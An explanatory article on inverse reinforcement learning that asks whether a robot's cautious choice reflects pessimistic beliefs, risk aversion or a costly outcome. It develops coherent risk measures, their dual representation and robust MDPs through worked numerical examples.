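# Risk aversion or pessimistic beliefs: what reward inference can learn from cautious behaviour

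## What can explain an agent's caution?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring an agent's reward, the numbers it assigns to outcomes, from its observed behaviour. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Roboticists use IRL to teach machines from human examples. Economists have their own version of IRL, which they use to predict how people would respond to changes such as a lower tax on new cars.

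Cautious behaviour is a hard case for reward inference. An agent that turns down a gamble with a good average payoff may dislike risk. It may also think the bad outcome is more likely than it is, or mind that outcome more than the observer supposes. The observer sees the same choice in all three cases. Which of these explanations can behaviour rule out, and under what assumptions?

### Rewards, dynamics and policies

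Both traditions describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of the two, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent is in some state, such as "at the depot", and picks an action, such as "take the fast road". The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The reward is a number measuring how good an outcome is to the agent, regardless of how likely it is. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

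Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks them at every step, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1 today. Putting the pieces together gives the Bellman equation for the value V of a state s:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big]$$

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and p(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by probability, and it takes the action with the highest total. An agent that ranks options this way is risk-neutral, meaning that only expected reward matters to it. It values a certain reward of 5 the same as an even chance of 0 or 10.

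The symbol p covers both the true dynamics, which are the probabilities in the world, and the believed dynamics, which are the probabilities the agent plans with. When the two differ, the agent can still plan flawlessly on its mistaken beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu and Schrater (2018) built simulated foraging agents that could do this, and jointly estimated an agent's reward and its internal model of the task from its observations and actions.

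Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from a policy. A large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper that introduced the task. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two simple examples. If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one the agent follows. Rescaling all rewards also leaves behaviour unchanged.

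Rawat and Rust show by counting that unknown beliefs make rewards even harder to infer. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy contains |S|(|A|−1) free numbers. Suppose the observer already knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the reward of one action in every state. Then |S|(|A|−1) rewards remain unknown, and the observer can solve for them. If the believed dynamics are also unknown, they add unknowns whose number grows with the square of the number of states, but the policy provides no new equations.

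### A delivery robot at a fork

A small example is enough to show the problem. A delivery robot can take a safe road, worth 5 for certain, or a fast road. The fast road is worth 10 with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 the robot crashes, which is worth −20. All rewards arrive at the same time, so discounting plays no part. The expected reward of the fast road is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 9 − 2 = 7.

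A risk-neutral robot with these rewards and accurate beliefs would take the fast road. This robot takes the safe one.

The robot may be cautious because it overestimates the chance of a crash. Let q be its estimate of that probability. If the robot is risk-neutral, it values the fast road at 10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q, which is less than 5 whenever q is greater than 1/6. A robot that puts the chance of a crash at 0.2, twice the true figure, values the fast road at 4 and avoids it.

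Perhaps the robot knows the odds and is averse to risk. This attitude can be modelled with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share of outcomes, where the size of that share is called the level, alpha. As Gagne and Dayan (2021) explain in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, CVaR is the ordinary mean at a level of 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as the level falls towards 0. If a hundred trips on the fast road are sorted from worst to best, ten crashes come before ninety safe arrivals. A robot with a level of 0.6 considers only the worst sixty trips, which are the ten crashes and fifty of the arrivals. Their average reward is (−200 + 500)/60 = 5, the same as for the safe road. At any level below 0.6, the crashes weigh more and the robot prefers the safe road. At a level of 0.5, the fast road's average is (−200 + 400)/50 = 4.

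Ten of those worst sixty trips are crashes. That is one sixth, the same fraction at which a pessimistic belief changes the decision. A theorem about coherent risk measures, a family of risk attitudes, shows that this match holds generally.

Engineers have practical reasons to build a robot with such an attitude. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) point out that a passenger would not be much reassured to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average, while a car that planned only for the worst case would never drive. CVaR lies between the average and the worst case, and in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision chose it as the measure of market risk for banks.

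The remaining possibility is that the robot is risk-neutral and has accurate beliefs, but a crash is worse for it than −20. If a crash is worth c, the fast road is worth 9 + 0.1c, which is less than 5 when c is below −40. At c = −50 the value is again 4. Designers sometimes produce caution this way, by raising the penalty for an accident, which Majumdar and Pavone warn can turn into "cost function hacking". Risk aversion in the economist's sense, a curved utility of money, also belongs here, because the reward is what the outcome is worth to the agent and already includes any such curve.

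| Explanation | Example | Value of the fast road | Robot takes the safe road if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic belief | Believes the crash probability is 0.2 | 4 | Believed probability is above 1/6 |
| Risk aversion | Maximises CVaR at level 0.5 | 4 | Level is below 0.6 |
| Costly crash | Assigns −50 to a crash | 4 | Reward of a crash is below −40 |

The ranges in the last column apply to each explanation on its own, and combining explanations widens them. For example, a robot might believe in a crash probability of 0.12, use a level of 0.9 and assign −30 to a crash. None of these alone would keep it off the fast road, but together they lower that road's value to about 4.7, so the robot takes the safe road.

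### Would more data settle it?

A single cautious choice might be a random error. Rawat and Rust show that IRL and economics have converged on the same formula for noisy behaviour, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 1, a risk-neutral robot with accurate beliefs and the original rewards would take the safe road about 12 percent of the time. The probability that it would do so on ten trips in a row is below one in a billion, so chance soon becomes an implausible explanation for repeated caution.

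Observing more choices at this fork does not help distinguish the three robots in the table. Each values the fast road at 4 and the safe road at 5, so with the same noise each takes the safe road about 73 percent of the time. The cause of their caution is therefore not identifiable from this fork. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

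An observer may also overlook caution altogether. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a laboratory task. Each of the 200 trials had two successive decisions, and the chance of a reward drifted over time. They compared a risk-neutral model with one in which people maximise CVaR. The CVaR model fitted about 40 percent of participants better, and many of those had a CVaR level below 0.2, which indicates strong risk aversion. Under the risk-neutral model, their behaviour had looked like slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice.

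A simulation shows how an observer who ignores risk aversion can mistake it for stubbornness. An agent starts with one option, which then stops giving rewards. A risk-neutral agent switches to the alternative on trial 10, but an agent with a risk-aversion level of 0.1 waits until trial 13 because it knows less about the alternative and is averse to that uncertainty.

The average gain in fit across all participants was small, so this does not prove that people compute CVaR. Gagne and Dayan also applied the measure to people's uncertainty about the odds. They acknowledge that the fitted level therefore combines a dislike of risk with a dislike of not knowing the odds.

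### Why the cause matters

The three robots make the same choice here but would choose differently in other situations. If the operator shows them an accurate accident record, the robot with the pessimistic belief lowers its estimate of the crash probability to 0.1, values the fast road at 7 and takes it. The other two already had the correct probability, so they still avoid the fast road. If the crash is replaced by a traffic jam that is also worth −20 and has the same known probability of 0.1, the robot that values a crash at −50 takes the fast road, because the −50 applied only to crashes. The CVaR robot still refuses. If instead a crash is as likely as a safe arrival and the reward for arriving is 80, the robot that values a crash at −50 values the fast road at 40 − 25 = 15 and takes it. At a level of 0.5, the CVaR robot averages over the worst half of trips, which are all crashes, so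 it would refuse however large the reward for arriving.

Rawat and Rust make the same point about rewards in general. Two rewards can produce identical behaviour under one set of dynamics and different behaviour under another, so a perfect fit to past choices does not guarantee good predictions once conditions change. People often infer a reward in order to predict behaviour under new conditions. The largest published application of reward inference they know of is a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Suppose drivers in a town avoid a road because they overestimate its accident rate. If the inferred reward represents this as a strong preference for safety, the model may send the same drivers on needless detours in places where their beliefs are accurate.

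Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested a mistake of this kind in simulation. Synthetic users compared pairs of possible actions for a robot moving among pedestrians, and some of these users gave extra weight to rare events and to losses. For those users, a learner that assumed ordinary averaging made worse choices than one that estimated their risk attitude along with the reward. For users who did average in the ordinary way, the simpler learner did better. The results are preliminary and involve no human subjects. Tung and colleagues suspect that the error is in the learned reward, but they measured the quality of the final choices, which is only indirect evidence of that.

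### What the observer has to assume

Observers usually get an answer by making assumptions about some of the unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true dynamics. An observer who assumes this and also that the robot is risk neutral must conclude from its choice that a crash is worth less than −40 to it. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) objected to assuming rational expectations because observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. He argued that researchers would do better to ask people for their subjective probabilities than to assume them.

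Sometimes it is safer to assume an agent's reward than its beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers assumed that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, let them infer what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) contains a similar method for AI agents. An agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter varies the hidden variable's probability and notes the value at which the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent expects equal utility from both, and its implicit estimates of their effects can be inferred from this equality.

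The same method partly works on the delivery robot. An observer can raise the reward for a safe arrival on the fast road until the robot switches to that road. The robot that believes the crash probability is 0.2 switches at 11.25, and an observer who knows the rewards and assumes risk neutrality can solve for 0.2. The CVaR robot also switches at 11.25, so the observer would infer the same pessimistic belief, although this robot knows the probability is 0.1. The robot with the larger crash penalty switches at about 11.11, and an observer who wrongly takes its crash reward to be −20 would infer a belief of about 0.196.

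In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact mathematical conditions on how far a demonstrator may depart from the standard models of behaviour before those models lead to false conclusions about its reward.

The observer cannot avoid making assumptions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a policy does not split uniquely into a reward and a way of planning, and that a preference for simple explanations fails to single out the true split. A robot with the original rewards and accurate beliefs would also take the safe road if it always picked the option with the lower expected reward. To rule out this explanation, the observer has to assume something about how the robot plans, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that observation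 alone cannot supply that assumption.

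## Why does risk aversion look like expected reward under pessimistic probabilities?

The CVaR robot and the pessimistic robot both give up the fast road when the fraction of crashes reaches one sixth. Their thresholds match because of a theorem about agents that assign a single value to each uncertain reward. If the way an agent assigns these values satisfies four axioms, it values every option as a risk-neutral agent would if an adversary chose the probabilities.

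### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed the axioms in *Coherent Measures of Risk* and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. In finance, their subject, the risk of a position is the amount of capital that would make it acceptable, as Föllmer and Weber (2015) explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. For rewards, we reverse the sign so that higher is better. Let X be an uncertain reward that pays x_i in outcome i, and let ρ(X) be the certain reward that the agent considers equally good.

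- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). The agent never prefers an option that is worse whatever happens.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for every certain amount c. A guaranteed bonus of 3 raises the value by exactly 3.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(tX) = tρ(X) for every t ≥ 0. Doubling all the rewards doubles the value.
- Preference for diversification: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Two risks held together are worth at least as much as the two valued separately, because one may turn out well when the other turns out badly.

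Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in the tutorial *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, motivate the third axiom by arguing that converting all prices from dollars to euros should not change a decision. Expected reward and the worst possible reward both satisfy all four axioms.

Some common ways of being careful do not look like expected reward under pessimistic probabilities. One is value at risk, long the industry standard in banking. It is the highest reward that the agent will fall short of with no more than a chosen probability. Föllmer and Weber show that it can penalise diversification. Suppose a van loses its load, worth 1, with probability 0.08, and the chosen probability is 0.1. Value at risk is then 0, because the chance of a loss is below 0.1. If the agent splits the load equally between two such vans that fail independently, the chance of losing at least half of it is about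 0.15, so value at risk falls to −0.5. CVaR at a level of 0.1 rises with the split, from −0.8 to about −0.53.

Another method takes the mean and subtracts λ times the root-mean-square shortfall below it. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, show that this is coherent if λ is at most 1 but can violate monotonicity above that. At λ = 2, a free lottery ticket that pays 1 with probability 0.1 has a value of about −0.09, so the agent would pay to get rid of it even though it cannot lose money.

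### The dual representation

For finitely many outcomes, the theorem is that ρ satisfies the four axioms if and only if

$$\rho(X) = \min_{q \in Q} \mathbb{E}_q[X] = \min_{q \in Q} \sum_i q_i x_i$$

for some non-empty, closed and convex set Q of probability distributions. Closed means that Q includes its boundary, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members. The set is called the risk envelope. One can picture an adversary who looks at the option and then picks the distribution in Q that gives it the lowest expected reward. The formula applies to a single choice with one uncertain total, and repeated decisions need further conditions.

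One direction of the proof is short. Suppose ρ(X) is the lowest expected reward of X under any q in some set Q. If X pays at least as much as Y in every outcome, its expected reward is at least as high under every q, so ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). Adding a guaranteed bonus c raises the expected reward under every q by c, and multiplying the rewards by t ≥ 0 multiplies every expected reward by t, so ρ changes in the same way. For the sum of two options, ρ(X + Y) uses the same q for both, while ρ(X) and ρ(Y) can each use a different q. Choosing q separately can't give a higher total, so ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

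The converse is harder to prove because the proof has to construct probabilities from a rule that may be defined without them. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) gives a proof that a computer has checked in full. Converted from losses to rewards, the proof goes as follows.

1. Call an option acceptable if its value is at least 0. Treat each option as a point with one coordinate per outcome. By the last two axioms, adding acceptable options or scaling them up or down gives acceptable options, so these points form a convex cone. The first two axioms make ρ continuous, so the cone includes its boundary. By monotonicity, it also contains every option that never pays less than 0.
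2. Let Q be the set of distributions under which every acceptable option has an expected reward of at least 0. For any option X, subtracting the certain amount ρ(X) leaves an option with value 0, which is acceptable. Every q in Q therefore gives X an expected reward of at least ρ(X).
3. Now take any number b above ρ(X). The option X − b has a negative value, so it lies outside the cone. A plane through the origin separates a closed convex cone from any point outside it. The plane supplies a weight w_i for each outcome, such that the weighted sum of rewards is at least 0 for every acceptable option and negative for X − b.
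4. None of the weights is negative, because an option that pays 1 in one outcome and 0 in all others is acceptable. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a probability distribution. This distribution belongs to Q and gives X an expected reward below b. Since b can be as close to ρ(X) as one likes, the lowest expected reward over Q is exactly ρ(X).

The pessimistic probabilities in this proof are the rescaled weights of a separating plane. The proof holds even if the agent doesn't believe them or has never thought about probabilities.

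Each coherent measure has only one closed and convex envelope. It consists of every distribution q under which each option X has an expected reward of at least ρ(X). Ang and colleagues state this formula for losses. If two different closed and convex envelopes represented the same measure, one of them would contain a distribution outside the other. A plane would separate that distribution from the other envelope, and the plane's coefficients would define an option whose value differed between the two envelopes, so they could not represent the same measure. An observer who knew the agent's value for every conceivable option could therefore work out Q, but Q may not be enough to identify the reference probability, the distribution that the agent regards as correct.

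For the delivery robot, a distribution is a single crash probability, so every envelope is an interval of crash probabilities. The fast road pays less in a crash than on arrival, so the adversary always picks the top of the interval. Whatever formula a coherent robot uses, it therefore values this road exactly as a risk-neutral robot with that crash probability would. One such formula is the mean minus λ times the typical shortfall. With λ = 1, the fast road has a mean of 7 and a typical shortfall of about 8.54, so its value is about −1.54. A risk-neutral robot gives the road the same value if it believes that the crash probability is about 0.385.

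### The envelope of CVaR

Let p be the reference probability. Let m_i be the amount of probability that the worst α share takes from outcome i. This is at most p_i, and the amounts add up to α. Filling the share from the worst outcome upwards makes the average as low as these limits allow. Dividing each amount by α gives a probability distribution, q_i = m_i/α, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min\Big\{ \sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_i q_i = 1 \Big\}.$$

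The envelope of CVaR at level α contains every distribution in which each outcome's probability is at most 1/α times its original value. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give the example of three equally likely rewards, 10, 5 and 2, with α = 1/2. The adversary can raise each probability from 1/3 to at most 2/3. It puts 2/3 on the reward of 2 and the remaining 1/3 on the reward of 5, which gives an expected reward of 3, compared with about 5.7 under the original probabilities.

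At a level of 0.25, the adversary can at most quadruple a probability. The worst quarter of trips on the fast road consists of all the crashes, with probability 0.1, and 0.15 of the safe arrivals. The value of the road is

(0.1 × (−20) + 0.15 × 10)/0.25 = −0.5/0.25 = −2.

A risk-neutral robot that believes the crash probability is 0.4 calculates an expected reward of 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 10 = −2. A risk-neutral robot with accurate beliefs also gets −2 if its reward for a crash is −110, because 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−110) = −2. The same three-way match exists at other levels.

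| CVaR level | Highest crash probability in the envelope | Value of the fast road | Crash reward that gives a risk-neutral, accurate robot this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 7 | −20 |
| 0.6 | 1/6 | 5 | −40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | −50 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | −2 | −110 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −20 | −290 |

The theorem covers only the match between the second and third columns. The crash rewards in the last column depend on the reward for a safe arrival. If that reward were 20, the robot with a level of 0.25 would value the fast road at 4, and so would the risk-neutral robot that believes the crash probability is 0.4. The robot that values a crash at −110 would value the road at 7.

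The correct calculation of CVaR averages reward over the worst α share of outcomes, counting only as many outcomes at the threshold as it needs to fill that share. A common shortcut instead averages over every outcome with a reward no higher than the threshold, which gives the wrong answer here. On the fast road at a level of 0.25, the threshold is 10 and every trip has a reward of 10 or less, so the shortcut averages over all trips and returns 7. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh warn that the shortcut is not coherent when single outcomes have positive probability.

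Their main example applies the theorem to a driver's choice among three car insurance options. In a given period, the driver has a 7.5 percent chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5 percent chance of a major one costing $10,000. The driver can go without insurance, pay $112 for a policy with a $2,000 deductible, or pay $322 for one with a $100 deductible. The expected rewards are −$237.50, −$272 and −$330, so a risk-neutral driver buys no insurance. CVaR at a level of 0.25 gives −$950, −$752 and −$354, which reverses the ranking. A risk-neutral driver who thinks each kind of accident is four times as likely as it really is, at 30 percent and 2 percent, calculates the same three figures as expected rewards.

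One distribution is enough for all three policies because accidents lower the reward under each of them. In general, the adversary chooses a distribution separately for each option. A fixed pessimistic belief, by contrast, is an envelope with only one member, such as a crash probability of exactly 0.4. The CVaR robot's envelope at a level of 0.25 is the whole interval from 0 to 0.4, but both envelopes give the fast road a value of −2.

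### From the average to the worst case

If an agent's reference probability p is accurate, the smallest envelope contains only p, so the adversary has no choice and the agent is risk-neutral. The largest envelope contains every distribution, so the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. On the fast road, CVaR already reaches this worst case at a level of 0.1, because the worst 10% of outcomes are all crashes.

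Ang and colleagues prove that a weighted average of coherent measures is coherent and that its envelope is the same weighted average of their envelopes. For example, a robot that gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.25 values the fast road at (7 − 2)/2 = 2.5. Its envelope contains crash probabilities from 0.05 to 0.25, and the expected reward at a crash probability of 0.25 is also 2.5. If an agent instead takes the lower of two coherent values for each option, its envelope contains both original envelopes and every mixture of their members.

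An agent with a coherent risk measure is not necessarily averse to every risk. Suppose a robot accepts a forecast of rain with probability 0.3 but assumes the worst possible outcome in each kind of weather. This measure is coherent, and its envelope contains every distribution over the possible outcomes that gives rain probability 0.3. The robot values the fast road at −20, since a crash is possible in any weather. But a bet that pays 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains has a mean of 7, and the robot values it at exactly 7. Ang and colleagues show that, with finitely many outcomes, a coherent agent values every uncertain option below its mean only if p lies in the interior of the envelope, meaning that the envelope also contains every distribution close enough to p.

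The envelope Q can also be the set of distributions that an agent considers possible when it doesn't know the odds. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues use this double meaning in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, and illustrate it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn when red pays $10, and they still prefer it when black pays instead. No single belief about the second urn can make it strictly worse for both colours, but an envelope can. If the chance of red in the second urn may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a draw from it is worth $4 whichever colour pays, compared with $5 for the first urn.

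The mathematics is the same whether the agent knows p and dislikes risk or does not know p and prepares for the worst. An engineer can therefore handle both attitudes with one model, but this equivalence is a drawback for an observer who wants to know which attitude produced the behaviour.

### Where the theorem stops

Positive homogeneity is the most disputed of the four axioms. It implies that an acceptable gamble stays acceptable at any multiple of its stakes, which Föllmer and Weber call questionable from a financial point of view. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which need not satisfy the axiom. These usually have a dual representation too, but the adversary incurs a penalty that depends on the distribution it chooses. Coherent measures are the special case in which the penalty is either zero or infinite, so the adversary can use some distributions without penalty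 and cannot use the rest.

The best-known member of the wider class is entropic risk. With a parameter θ > 0 for the strength of the aversion, it is

$$\rho_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-\theta X}\big] = \min_q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{\theta} H(q \mid p) \Big\}.$$

Here H(q | p) is the relative entropy, the sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i) over all outcomes. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. To find the adversary's choice, let q* be the distribution with q*_i proportional to p_i exp(−θx_i). Substituting it into the definition of relative entropy gives

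$$\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \frac{1}{\theta} H(q \mid p) = \rho_\theta(X) + \frac{1}{\theta} H(q \mid q^*).$$

The last term is zero at q = q* and positive everywhere else, so the adversary picks q*, which is the reference probability with an exponential tilt towards low rewards.

At θ = 0.1, the tilt raises the robot's crash probability from 0.1 to about 0.69. The fast road's expected reward under the tilted probabilities is about −10.7, and the penalty adds back about 10.0, so the robot values the road at about −0.7. The robot is pessimistic here too, but its value for the road includes the penalty as well as the expected reward under its tilted probabilities.

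The entropic robot's tilt also depends on the size of the stakes. If every reward at the fork is a tenth as large, the robot values the fast road at about 0.66 and the safe road at 0.5, so it switches to the fast one. The CVaR robot with a level of 0.25 values the fast road at −0.2, so it stays on the safe road as before.

Entropic risk satisfies translation invariance, because the formula shows that a guaranteed bonus c raises the entropic value by exactly c. It violates positive homogeneity, but it still has a robust representation in the penalised form above. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh's slides wrongly list it as violating translation invariance and having no robust representation. The slides also mention a related coherent risk measure, which replaces the penalty with a limit and lets the adversary use any distribution whose relative entropy stays below a fixed number. With a limit of about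 0.31, the adversary can raise the crash probability to 0.4, which again makes the fast road worth −2.

Economists usually model risk aversion differently, with a concave utility function u, a curve that flattens as the payoff grows. The agent maximises the expected value of u(X), where X is a raw payoff such as money. This expected utility is generally not a coherent risk measure of X. Suppose the numbers at the fork are amounts of money and u(x) = √(x + 20). The fast road has an expected utility of 0.9 × √30, or about 4.93, and the safe road has √25 = 5, so the robot takes the safe road. Now add a guaranteed payment of 100 on both roads. The expected utilities become about 11.26 for the fast road and 11.18 for the safe one, so the robot switches to the fast road. A robot using a coherent risk measure could not switch, because translation invariance adds 100 to the value of both roads.

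The certain payoff equivalent to an expected utility satisfies both translation invariance and positive homogeneity only if the utility function is linear, in which case it is just the expected payoff. Föllmer and Weber cite a result, going back to Bruno de Finetti in 1931, that such an equivalent satisfies translation invariance only if the utility function is exponential or linear. The exponential case is entropic risk, which fails positive homogeneity.

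A utility function can still generate a coherent measure through the optimised certainty equivalent. The agent splits the payoff into a certain part t and an uncertain remainder, values the whole at t plus the expected utility of the remainder, and chooses the t that maximises this value. If u is flat for gains and has a slope of 1/α for losses, the result is CVaR at level α. For the fast road at a level of 0.25, the best t is 10, and the value is 10 + 4 × 0.1 × (−30) = −2. The kink in the utility function falls at a payoff of t, so its position depends on the option being valued, whereas ordinary expected utility uses the same curve for every option.

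Majumdar and colleagues write that expected utility theory "is a special case of a coherent risk model". This is true only if the numbers in the model are already utilities and the envelope contains only p, which makes the agent risk-neutral about those numbers. It is false if the numbers are amounts of money and the agent's utility is curved. If we count the curve as part of the reward, the robot with the square-root utility is cautious because a crash has a very low reward. When its utilities are rescaled so that the safe road is worth 5 and a safe arrival on the fast road is worth 10, the crash is worth about −47. A risk-neutral robot with accurate beliefs and those three rewards would make the same choice.

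## Does the equivalence hold when decisions unfold over time?

The duality theorem covers a single choice with one uncertain total reward. A delivery robot makes many trips, and it can apply a risk measure to them in two ways. Nested risk applies the measure at every step to whatever may happen next, while static risk applies it once, to the total reward of the whole sequence. Expected reward is the same either way, because averaging the averages from each step gives the overall average, but CVaR generally differs.

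Suppose the robot takes the fast road twice, with independent trips and no discounting. Each trip is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The total is then 20 with probability 0.81, −10 with probability 0.18 and −40 with probability 0.01, and its mean is 14. A robot that uses static CVaR at a level of 0.10 averages the worst tenth of these totals, which contains every double crash and half of the single crashes:

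(0.01 × (−40) + 0.09 × (−10))/0.1 = −13.

A robot that uses nested CVaR works backwards from the second trip. The worst tenth of outcomes on that trip are all crashes, so the trip is worth −20. Before the first trip, the robot therefore faces a total of −20 plus either 10 or −20. The worst tenth of these outcomes are again all crashes, so the two trips together are worth −40.

Both values are expected rewards under probabilities that an adversary chose. The adversary has different powers in the two cases, and these determine whether its probabilities could be the beliefs of a risk-neutral robot.

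### Applying the measure at every step

Ruszczyński introduced nested risk measures for Markov decision processes in 2010. Their main attraction is time consistency. Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, define this to mean that if one prospect is less risky than another in every state the agent could be in tomorrow, it is also less risky today. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, cite a proof that a risk measure has this property only if it is built up step by step.

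Let ρ with the subscript s,a be a coherent risk measure whose reference probabilities are the dynamics p(s′ | s,a). The risk-averse Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \rho_{s,a}\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

The reward may now depend on the next state s′, since a trip on the fast road can end in a crash or a safe arrival. Replacing the risk measure with its dual representation gives

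$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{q \in Q(s,a)} \sum_{s'} q(s') \big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \,\big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of a robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary picks the dynamics from a permitted set. Here the adversary picks a distribution independently for each state and action. Researchers call such a set SA-rectangular.

Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012), proved this equivalence for problems with a finite number of steps. His definition of equivalence requires the optimal action to be the same in every state, whatever the parameters of the problem. For CVaR at level α, the adversary can multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. Osogami's proof also covers weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. He introduced these because at a low level the adversary can give good outcomes zero probability, while at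 a high level it can barely change the probabilities.

Bäuerle and Glauner extend the theory to continuous states and unbounded costs. They show that with a coherent measure and an infinite horizon, the agent has a stationary optimal policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step.

The equivalence also holds for convex risk measures such as entropic risk, where the adversary incurs a penalty for departing from the reference probabilities. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove that the risk-averse agent and the agent facing the penalised adversary assign the same value to every action in every state. The adversary's best reply is also stationary.

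Zhang and colleagues' definition differs from Ruszczyński's when the agent acts at random. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between the two roads and uses CVaR at a level of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues value each road separately and then average the two values, which gives (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. Ruszczyński applies the risk measure to the coin toss and the trip together. The worst quarter of outcomes then consists of crashes, with probability 0.05, and safe-road trips, with probability 0.2, so the value is (−1 + 1)/0.25 = 0. Under his definition, the adversary can also distort the coin toss, so the permitted set depends on the robot's policy. Inverse reinforcement learning usually treats choices as noisy, so an observer has to decide which definition applies.

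### When is one worst-case model enough?

The adversary in the robust Bellman equation moves after seeing the agent's action. For the agent to resemble a risk-neutral planner with mistaken beliefs, its policy must also be optimal against one set of dynamics that stays fixed while the planner compares actions. The policy and those dynamics then form a saddle point, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its own choice alone.

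With an SA-rectangular set, a saddle point follows directly from the Bellman equation. Let V* be the solution, and for each state and action let p*(s′ | s,a) be a distribution at which the minimum occurs. Then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p^*(s' \mid s,a) \big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big].$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for a risk-neutral agent that believes the dynamics are p*. That agent assigns every action the same value as the risk-averse agent does, so the two have the same optimal policies. The argument holds with finitely many states and actions, closed sets Q(s,a) that depend only on the current state and action, and a discount factor below 1. It also holds over a finite number of steps if the state includes the time. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) shows that with an SA-rectangular set the robust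 Bellman equation holds whether or not the agent and the adversary can remember the past.

The nested robot with a level of 0.10 therefore plans exactly like a risk-neutral robot that expects every trip on the fast road to end in a crash.

However, the model p* may be an odd belief, because it can assign the same event different probabilities depending on what the agent does. This makes sense if each road has its own hazards, but not if the hazard is rain that falls on both roads. A planner with a single belief about the rain must use the same probability for both roads, and sometimes no such belief reproduces the cautious choice.

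Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) give a simple counterexample in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*. Restated in terms of rewards, the example has an agent set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, after which a coin shows 0 or 1 with unknown probabilities. The reward is the squared distance between the dial and the coin. An agent that prepares for the worst sets the dial to 1/2, which guarantees a reward of 1/4. But a risk-neutral agent, whatever it believes about the coin, would choose one end of the dial, where it expects at least 1/2. The middle setting is optimal only against an adversary that adapts the coin to the dial, favouring 0 when the dial is low and 1 when it is high.

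Bäuerle and Glauner also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a worst-case belief that does not depend on the action. They assume that the state is a single number and that a higher number is never better for the agent. They also assume that the available actions form a convex set, the costs and transitions are convex functions, and the permitted sets are closed and bounded. The agent then does equally well whether it moves before or after the adversary. The worst-case belief may still vary with the state and the time.

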